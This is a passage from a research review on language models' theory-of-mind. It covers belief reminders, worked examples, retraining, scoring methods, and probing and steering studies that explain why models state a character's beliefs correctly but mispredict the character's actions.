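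How much a model writes doesn't seem to affect its accuracy much. With the cue, the three models averaged 230 to 298 tokens per behavior question and got 87% to 93% right. Without a cue, o1-preview averaged 536 tokens and got 84% right.

These hints might also work by pushing models toward whatever an unaware person would do. Only stories in which Mary knows about the mold could rule this out.

### Belief reminders

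A belief reminder puts the belief question and the model's own answer between the story and the applied question. Gu and colleagues tested it on eight models, which had to answer without writing any reasoning.

| Model | Belief | Behavior | Judgment | Behavior with reminder | Judgment with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 | 12.2 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 | 59.8 | 27.2 |
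| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2 | 23.6 | 16.7 | 61.1 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 | 89.5 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 | 82.8 | 42.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 64.4 | 9.6 | 93.5 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 19.5 | 90.1 | 54.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 | 96.9 | 84.1 |

A model that always acted on its reminder would score the same on behavior questions as on belief questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came within a point of this. Nearly two thirds of GPT-3.5's reminders wrongly stated that the character knew, so following them would have given it only 36.5% on behavior questions, but it scored even lower, at 12.2%. Even when its reminder was correct, it can't have predicted the right action more than about a third of the time.

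Much of the improvement in behavior scores may come from the signal that awareness matters. The awareness cue alone produced 57% of the reminder's gain for GPT-4o, 73% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 80% for Llama-3.1-405B. Telling the models what Mary believes apparently added less, as we would expect if they could already infer this.

The judgment scores are harder to reconcile with an omniscient default alone. With a reminder, the prompt included GPT-4o's own statement that Mary was unaware, but the model still called her purchase unreasonable in more than half of the stories. Llama-3.1-405B did so in about three quarters. Both did much better when they had the cue and room to write, even though they then had to infer the belief themselves. Their judgment errors therefore arose after they had the belief. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had much less trouble going from the belief to a judgment, and got 84.1%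 of the verdicts right without writing anything.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the reminder halved the judgment score, from about the level of guessing to 27.2%. The reminder asks whether Mary is likely to be aware that the bag has moldy chips in it, so it repeats the hidden fact as well as drawing attention to her beliefs. Mentioning the mold again may have made the model more likely to disapprove of the purchase, though this is a guess.

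Gu and colleagues tried many combinations of prompts, and the best one used the reminder, the cue and a chain of thought.

| Model | Behavior | Judgment | Average, including belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 94.9 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.9 | 96.5 | 97.1 |

This combination also corrected Claude's verdict on the coworker who invited William to play volleyball. Claude started from its earlier answer that the coworker was probably unaware of the spider bite and concluded that nobody could expect medical advice from someone who didn't know about it.

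Gu and colleagues conclude that the questions are answerable, because models can get nearly all of them right, and that the models are fragile, because they need so much guidance to do it. With this much help, all three models could evidently infer a verdict as well as an action from a stated belief.

### Comparing hints, examples and retraining

Saxena and colleagues test two general hypotheses about the explicit-to-applied gap. The capacity-limitation hypothesis is that models lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to behavior. The latent-competence hypothesis is that they have the relevant social knowledge but don't apply it consistently in ordinary use. A failure of composition would fit the first hypothesis, while an omniscient default or a pragmatic misreading would fit the second.

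They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-oss-20B on SimpleToM, OpenToM, DynToM and HiToM. Besides belief reminders and other prompts, they used worked examples, which are similar questions with the correct answers filled in. They also invented a form of brief retraining. For each test question, they attached a small set of trainable weights to the top quarter of the model's layers and adjusted these weights in three steps to make the correct answers to the worked examples more probable. The model then answered the test question, and they discarded the changes before the next one. This let them compare putting the examples in the model's prompt with training the model on them.

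On SimpleToM, each test question came with one worked example, which was always a behavior question.

| Help | Llama, behavior | Llama, judgment | Qwen, behavior | Qwen, judgment | GPT-oss, behavior | GPT-oss, judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 26.2 | 50.7 | 74.0 | 69.6 | 3.1 |
| Belief reminder | 63.2 | 34.0 | 62.0 | 85.4 | 74.8 | 17.6 |
| Worked example | 66.0 | 14.0 | 60.5 | 45.4 | 73.4 | 26.8 |
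| Retraining | 37.1 | 26.4 | 55.0 | 74.5 | 71.4 | 5.3 |
| Reminder and retraining | 69.7 | 33.7 | 66.4 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 18.7 |

The reminder and retraining together raised Llama's behavior score by 41 points, and the reminder alone accounts for 34 of them. Retraining alone improved none of the models much. Llama could evidently do much better on these questions without any change to its weights.

The worked example raised Llama's behavior score even more than the reminder did, but nearly halved its judgment score. Qwen's judgment score also fell, by 29 points. If the example had taught these models to take account of what a character knows, their judgment scores should have risen too, or at least not fallen. The example may instead have changed which kind of answer they preferred. In every example, the correct choice was what an unaware person would do, so a model could learn to choose the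 more ordinary action without considering anyone's beliefs. That habit would help with behavior questions but not with choosing between "reasonable" and "not reasonable".

GPT-oss improved on judgment, but a change in its preference for one answer could also explain this. It had called almost every action unreasonable, so any disruption of that pattern would move its score toward 50%, the score expected from guessing. With an example from an unrelated kind of story, it reached 42.2%, still below that level.

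Saxena and colleagues also included a prompt that told models to think step by step, but they never let the models write out the steps. Llama's judgment score still rose from 26.2% to 38.3%. The wording of such a prompt can therefore change a score even without written reasoning, so some of the gains that Gu and colleagues found from chain of thought may not have come from the steps the models wrote out.

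### Two sets of starting scores

Llama and Qwen also took part in the original SimpleToM tests, and their scores without any help were very different there.

| Model | Study | Belief | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gu and colleagues | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Saxena and colleagues | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Gu and colleagues | 76.4 | 25.3 | 23.4 |
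| Qwen-2.5-7B | Saxena and colleagues | 83.4 | 50.7 | 74.0 |

The scoring method is a likely reason. Gu and colleagues had models reply with the letter of an option, while Saxena and colleagues scored its full text by adding up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

*score(option) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(last token)*

Each token's probability depends on the prompt and the option's earlier tokens. Every logarithm is negative or zero, so a longer option tends to get a lower score. For example, an option with four tokens at a probability of 0.5 each has a total probability of about 0.063. An option with eight tokens at 0.6 each has a total of about 0.017, although each of its tokens is more probable.

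*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) explains that this kind of score also depends on how likely an option is regardless of the question. A model might assign a high probability to "report the moldy chips" just because moldy chips have already come up. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, describes two corrections. One divides the score by the number of characters in the option, and the other compares the option's probability with and without the question. Saxena and colleagues did not correct for length. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) found that results can depend on whether researchers score the text of the options or their labels.

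Length can't explain all the differences. "Not reasonable" is longer than "reasonable", so a preference for short options should raise judgment scores. Qwen's score was much higher with this method, but Llama's was much lower, and GPT-oss chose the longer option almost every time. The models must also have had different preferences between the two phrases, or the studies must have differed in some other way that mattered.

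Both studies found that a belief reminder made Llama-3.1-8B much better at predicting behavior, and its scores with the reminder were similar, at 59.8% and 63.2%. For judgment, the reminder lowered the score by 27 points in the original study but raised it by 8 in the later one, although the scores with the reminder were again fairly close, at 27.2% and 34.0%. The studies differ mostly in how well Llama did without the reminder, and this determines whether the reminder seems to help or harm.

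### Examples that reveal part of the answer

In the other collections, the worked examples were about the same story as the test question. This creates another problem, because an answer about one part of a story can contain information about another. For example, an answer stating where one character in a HiToM story thinks an object is can help a model work out where another character thinks it is. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that their examples may contain relevant facts, and ran a second version with examples from other stories.

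| Collection and model | No help | Examples from the same story | Examples from other stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM, Llama | 41.4 | 60.3 | 42.5 |
| HiToM, Qwen | 40.7 | 60.6 | 48.2 |
| OpenToM, Llama | 42.5 | 56.4 | 48.5 |
| OpenToM, Qwen | 40.5 | 60.4 | 42.3 |
| DynToM, Llama | 19.7 | 32.6 | 30.4 |
| DynToM, Qwen | 35.7 | 39.9 | 39.2 |

On HiToM and OpenToM, more than half of the improvement disappeared when the examples came from other stories, and for Llama on HiToM, nearly all of it did. The examples seem to have helped mainly by revealing something about the story, so the improvement is poor evidence of a hidden ability to reason about it. On DynToM, most of the improvement remained, which suggests that the examples clarified what the questions required or how to approach them.

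Something similar may affect SimpleToM. Its stories include mild and severe versions of the same hidden fact, and the correct action is the same in each. If a worked example came from another version of the test story, it could contain the right answer word for word. GPT-oss did just as well on behavior questions with examples from unrelated kinds of story, so it didn't depend on seeing the answer in an example. The published results don't show whether Llama did.

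### Improvement through training

According to Saxena and colleagues, an improvement proves that ordinary testing understates what a model can achieve. The model may still have lacked some of the knowledge it needed, because a worked example or a change to the weights could have supplied it.

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-7B on several collections of theory-of-mind questions. The model's accuracy on two-option questions about false beliefs in FANToM's conversations rose from 27.0% to 91.5%. But on questions about the same kind of conversation that required a list of the characters who knew something, its accuracy was 40.9%, slightly lower than before training. If the model had begun to use a hidden understanding of who knows what, it should have improved on both kinds of question.

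Sarangi and Salam trained the model on HiToM questions with up to three levels of belief, such as what Ann thinks Bob thinks Carl believes. The model then answered 94.2% of the four-level questions correctly, but only 73.3% of the one-level questions. It hadn't been trained on four-level questions, which should have been the hardest.

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation. A simple rule correctly answers 95% of HiToM questions, and 99% of those with three or four levels. The rule is to name the place where the object was when the first person in the chain left the scene, and to ignore everyone else. This weakens the evidence from Saxena's brief retraining, which produced its largest gains on HiToM. Retraining on worked answers raised Llama's score there from 41.4% to 54.4%, while retraining on the text of the stories made no difference.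 The worked answers may have helped by leading Llama to a rule like this one.

A shortcut might also explain a result in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025). Training a 7-billion-parameter model to copy correct answers produced a score of 86.5% on HiToM, slightly higher than the 84.5% from reinforcement learning.

Training can teach more than shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues looked for collections without obvious shortcuts, and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-7B to reason in writing about OpenToM. Its accuracy rose from 62.0% to 71.0% on ExploreToM and from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, two collections it hadn't trained on. Training a model only on OpenToM's questions about what one character thinks also raised its accuracy on questions about what one character thinks another thinks, from 45.7% to 74.3%.

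They then removed the final answer from the trained model's reasoning and gave the rest to the original model. The original model's accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46.4% to 74.7%, so it could follow good reasoning that it didn't produce on its own. This resembles the case of a model that can use a belief when reminded of it but doesn't retrieve it unprompted. However, reasoning can make the answer obvious even without its last line.

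The brief retraining on SimpleToM is somewhat better evidence of an existing ability than weeks of training would be, because three small adjustments based on one example can't teach a model much about other minds but could easily change which of two kinds of answer it tends to give.

### When help doesn't work

Failure to improve is also hard to interpret, because the model may have needed a different kind of help. The table of mental states that Saxena and colleagues supplied left Llama at only 22.0% on DynToM, which by itself might have suggested that the model couldn't do better. But four worked examples from other stories raised its score to 30.4%, without giving any information about the characters in the test story.

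Even with the most effective help, all three models answered most DynToM questions incorrectly. Failure with many kinds of help makes it more likely that the models lack the ability, but Saxena and colleagues say their results don't resolve the capacity-limitation hypothesis. GPT-oss scored between 12% and 15% on DynToM whatever help it had, and guessing would give about 14%. These scores are especially weak evidence of incapacity because GPT-oss is a reasoning model, and none of the tests let it write out its reasoning before it chose an answer.

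## What models' internal representations reveal

A hint changes the model's input, so a better score doesn't prove that the model had already inferred what Mary knows. Researchers can look for information about what she knows in the model's activations.

### Reading activations and changing them

To train a probe, a researcher runs a model on many stories, records its activations *x*, and labels each story with the fact of interest, such as whether the character is aware of something. The researcher then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* that make this estimate match the labels as closely as possible:

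*estimated probability = σ(w · x + b)*

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Even if the probe also works on new stories, the model's later layers may not use the information the probe reads. A complicated probe might do the inference itself, which is one reason researchers prefer simple ones.

Steering tests whether the model uses the information. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the researcher adds a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs. In a related method called patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies some activations from one run into the other. If the answer changes to match the copied information, the model was using it.

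People take different risks after a settled loss than after one that is still open. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a direction in layer 18 of Google's Gemma 3 4B that separated settled outcomes from open ones, including in prompts they hadn't used to find it. They then steered the model along this direction while it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median wager didn't change at any strength they tried. The average rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered toward "settled" or toward "open", so the direction wasn't controlling the choice.

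### Signals for the character and for the reader

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of beliefs inside Mistral-7B, an early open model, using BigToM's stories. In the story about Noor, she either sees her coworker swap the oat milk for almond milk or doesn't. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and trained one kind of probe to predict whether it was true from Noor's point of view, and another to predict whether it was true for an all-knowing reader.

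The researchers trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Probes on many heads could identify the all-knowing reader's view. For the character's view, most probes did no better than guessing, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. The model therefore had some information about what Noor believed, though in far fewer heads than it had information about the reader's view.

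Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads. The table shows Mistral's percentage of correct answers about what characters believe and what they will do.

| Direction of the push | Belief, character unaware | Belief, character aware | Action, character unaware | Action, character aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 95 | 30 | 92 |
| Random | 33 | 97 | 29 | 92 |
| Toward the character's view | 30 | 96 | 30 | 91 |
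| Against the all-knowing view | 49 | 84 | 29 | 93 |
| Toward "true for the character, false in fact" | 66 | 85 | 41 | 88 |

Strengthening the character's view did not help. Weakening the all-knowing view raised accuracy on false beliefs by 16 points, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that it had been outweighing the character's view. An omniscient default would work in much the same way, with the right information present but outweighed. Zhang's comparison of models writing as a character and as the scene's author couldn't identify such a cause, because it covered only what the models wrote.

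The support is weaker for questions about actions, which matter most here. Pushing against the all-knowing view did not change Mistral's answers to them. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same push raised accuracy on actions from 48% to 57% when the character was unaware, but it left accuracy on false beliefs almost unchanged and lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 73% to 65%.

The researchers' "all-knowing view" may also be something simpler than a point of view. They label it only by whether the statement is true in the story, and a model could represent that without answering as a narrator.

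Steering can also shift a model's bias without improving its grasp of who knows what. The last steering intervention in the table raised DeepSeek's accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered it on true beliefs from 73% to 63%. The share of stories in which it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. Mistral's gain was more genuine, since it got both versions right in 58% of stories, up from 31%.

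Zhu and colleagues also took the direction they found with belief questions and applied it to action questions. Mistral's accuracy for unaware characters rose from 30% to 40%, almost as much as with a direction found on the action questions. So at least some of the information Mistral uses to answer belief questions can influence the actions it predicts.

But Mistral had no explicit-to-applied gap to explain, because it got most of the false-belief questions wrong too. The same paper lists models that did have one, including an early version of Anthropic's Claude, but outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations. When the character was unaware, that version got 82% of the belief questions right and 28% of the action questions.

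The character's view may be easier to find in other models. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that many attention heads represent it in LLaVA-Next-Video, which processes video as well as text. Van Duijn and colleagues describe work by Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues, who found that these signals become more reliable with larger models and with instruction training. However, irrelevant changes to the prompt disrupted them, while signals for the all-knowing view stayed fairly stable. This could help explain why some of the models Zhang tested accounted for a character's limited view in one layout of a scene but not in another.

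### Detecting a mismatch and retrieving an answer

Zhu's probes show where some information is in a model, but not how the model gets from a story to an answer. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland traced more of that process, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, either out of her sight or while she watches. The model has to answer where Alice would go to find the truck.

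The researchers built pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. In some pairs, Alice's belief is out of date in one story and current in the other, but the researchers swapped the streets to keep the answer the same. In others, her belief is out of date in both stories, but the answer differs. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from one prompt to the other and measured how much the model's preference between the two streets shifted.

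The heads that mattered fell into two largely separate groups. Those in layers 29 to 35 responded to divergence, a mismatch between what Alice believes and how the world now is, while those in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the answer. When a pair of prompts differed in both divergence and the answer, the sum of each head's two separate effects predicted its combined effect with a correlation of 0.98.

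The divergence heads weren't specific to minds. Much the same heads responded when a photograph no longer matched the scene, and when a variable in a Python program kept its old value because the program had copied it. Sahin and colleagues extracted a divergence direction from each kind of prompt and used each direction to steer answers about beliefs. The photograph direction moved them slightly more than the belief direction did, and the code direction moved them about three quarters as much. Transfer from beliefs to code was weaker, with the belief direction having only 36% of the code direction's effect.

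This is good evidence against the crudest version of shallow pattern matching. If a model had memorized stories about people leaving rooms, we would not expect it to answer them with components that also track copied variables. But Sahin and colleagues used only three story templates, and they accept that a very abstract template could still produce these results. Their stories also state whether Alice sees the move, so the experiment does not show whether a model can infer, as SimpleToM requires, that people cannot see through a Pringles can.

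The model also composed two steps in a single pass. It detected the mismatch in earlier layers and used it to choose an answer in later ones, even though the question was about where Alice would go and never mentioned her beliefs.

"Elm Avenue" is both where Alice thinks the truck is and where she will go, so a model that retrieves it needs no further step from belief to behavior. But a model that knows Mary is unaware of the mold must still infer that she will pay for the chips. The retrieval heads may also have nothing to find, because Mary's story, unlike Alice's, describes only the true state of affairs. The mechanism could therefore work and still not help a model on SimpleToM.

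### Looking back through the story

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model keeps track of which character holds which belief. In one story, Bob fills an opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person couldn't have seen it being filled.

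Researchers found that Meta's Llama-3-70B uses a process they call a lookback. As the model reads, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and stores these marks with the drink. When a question names a character and a container, the model uses their marks to find the matching drink. It first retrieves whether the drink was first or second, then uses that to retrieve the drink's name.

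A patching experiment separated the last two steps. The correct answer to the first prompt was "coffee", the second drink mentioned in its story. The correct answer to the second prompt was "tea", the first drink mentioned in its story. The researchers copied activations from the end of the second prompt into the end of the first. Activations from after layer 56 made the model answer "tea". Activations from layers 34 to 52 made it answer "beer", which was the first drink in the first prompt's story but the wrong answer to both prompts. In those layers, the activations evidently represented "the first drink" rather than any particular word.

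In other stories, a sentence says that Bob can observe Carla. In layers 24 to 31, the model uses a further lookback to apply this fact to the question. This makes information about who saw what available early enough for the model to use when it retrieves its answer in layers 52 to 56. That information might arrive later in SimpleToM, where the model first has to infer that the character can't see something.

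Prakash and colleagues point out that a model processes a story before the question appears, so it makes sense to store the pieces and combine them when needed. If models process Mary's story this way, a question about her awareness would make them combine the relevant pieces, while one about her behavior might not. That would produce an omniscient default without any competition between standpoints. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers analyzed 80 samples of belief questions that the model answered correctly and no questions about actions.

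### Agents that don't act on what they represent

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares what Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-oss-20B represent internally with what they do in three games with hidden information. In the simplest game, the model and its opponent each choose A or B in every round. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate from earlier rounds. The others are a form of poker with hidden cards and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word.

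The researchers used probes to estimate the hidden facts from the models' activations just before the models acted. These estimates were more accurate than the models' stated answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder probe.

In the A-or-B game, the researchers could calculate what a model would earn by acting on the probe's estimate. If *b* is the estimated probability that the opponent plays A, then the expected payoff of an action is:

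*expected payoff = b × payoff against A + (1 − b) × payoff against B*

Choosing the action with the higher expected payoff would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play. Acting on its decoded estimate would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

These figures overstate how much of the problem lies in using beliefs. The payoffs were random numbers, so in about half of the games one action has the higher payoff whatever the opponent does. A model that chooses the other action in those games is making a mistake unrelated to its opponent. The decoded estimate is also close to a simple count of the opponent's past moves, and a probe trained on the raw history did nearly as well. The estimate shows the information was available to the model, but it's a modest example of a belief.

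One trivial source of error was that the models were biased toward the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the better action, but were much less reliable when B was better. Sobotka and colleagues also steered the models toward a different estimate of the opponent. In the A-or-B game, this moved their choices in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the decoded estimate into the prompt changed the models' actions much more, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. Belief reminders worked far better for behavior questions on SimpleToM, perhaps because predicting that an unaware shopper will pay takes less calculation than finding the best move.

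The gap narrowed in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini it largely closed with two actions, then reopened with three.

Okcu and colleagues studied GPT-oss-20B in a grid world where it could see the whole map. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into it. They also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. Only 14 of the 682 changes in that preference coincided with a change in whether its reports about the current state were correct, so most of the changes didn't come from correcting a false belief about the grid.

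Adding text influenced the model's moves far more than changing its activations did. When the model's preference for a move was still below 70%, adding a sentence that called its second choice correct switched the preferred move every time. Steering the activations toward a particular move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Even replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning redirected the move in only 20.8% of cases at the best layer. This may partly explain why belief reminders work well, since they put the belief into text.

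These studies bear on Mary only by analogy. The models were estimating facts about the world or an opponent, such as a position or a hidden card, not someone's false beliefs. The grid world had no second point of view, so an omniscient default can't have caused the errors there. The studies do show that a model can represent a fact accurately and fail to act on it for reasons unrelated to perspective, such as a preference for the letter A.

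### A test with matched questions

No published study appears to have probed a model on matched belief and applied questions where it answers the belief question correctly but the applied question incorrectly. Zhu and colleagues came closest, but the model they used failed both. Saxena and colleagues used SimpleToM's matched questions and adjusted the models' weights, but didn't examine what the activations represented.

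Llama-3.1-405B would be a good model to study because it has a large gap on SimpleToM, its activations can be inspected, and Prakash and colleagues have already traced lookbacks in it.

The experimenter would again need stories in which the character knows the key fact, such as the one with the clear tub, because a probe for awareness needs examples of both aware and unaware characters. The experimenter should train the probe on some of SimpleToM's ten situations and test it on the others, so that it can't succeed by recognizing words like "clear". The experimenter would then ask the model what Mary will do, without mentioning her awareness, and read the probe at every layer before the model answers.

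Patching activations between the two versions of each story would show the layer by which the model's choice of action is fixed. Beyond that layer, changing the awareness signal would no longer change the answer, so a signal that first appeared there would be too late to affect it.

| Signal that Mary is unaware | Explanation it would favor | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Absent even when the model says she is unaware | Shallow pattern matching | Check whether the model still says "unaware" when she can see the mold |
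| Present for the awareness question, absent for the behavior question | An omniscient default that lasts until a question raises her point of view | Add an awareness cue and see whether the signal appears |
| Present in time, but the model still predicts that she reports the mold | An omniscient default in which the hidden fact outweighs her view | Push against the signal for the hidden fact |
| Present only after the model has settled on an action | A failure of composition | Copy the signal into an earlier layer and let the model continue |

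A pragmatic misreading doesn't have its own row because a model that interpreted the question as being about what Mary should do might not represent her awareness, or might represent it but not use it because it seemed irrelevant. The question about what a camera at the register filmed would help identify a misreading.

A signal that was present in time but had no effect could also reflect a different failure of composition, in which the model can't infer what someone will do from their ignorance, even when it has the information. The follow-up would help test this, because if weakening the signal for the mold corrected the answer, the model could evidently make that inference. The same weakening should not change the answer when Mary has seen the mold. If it did, it would only be biasing the model toward "pay", as steering seems to have biased DeepSeek toward false beliefs.

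An absent signal would be the hardest result to interpret, because a simple probe finds only information that a weighted sum can extract, and the model might represent Mary's ignorance in some other form. Comparing the two questions reduces this problem. If the same probe worked when the question was about her awareness but failed when it was about her behavior, the model must either represent her ignorance differently for the behavior question or not represent it at all.
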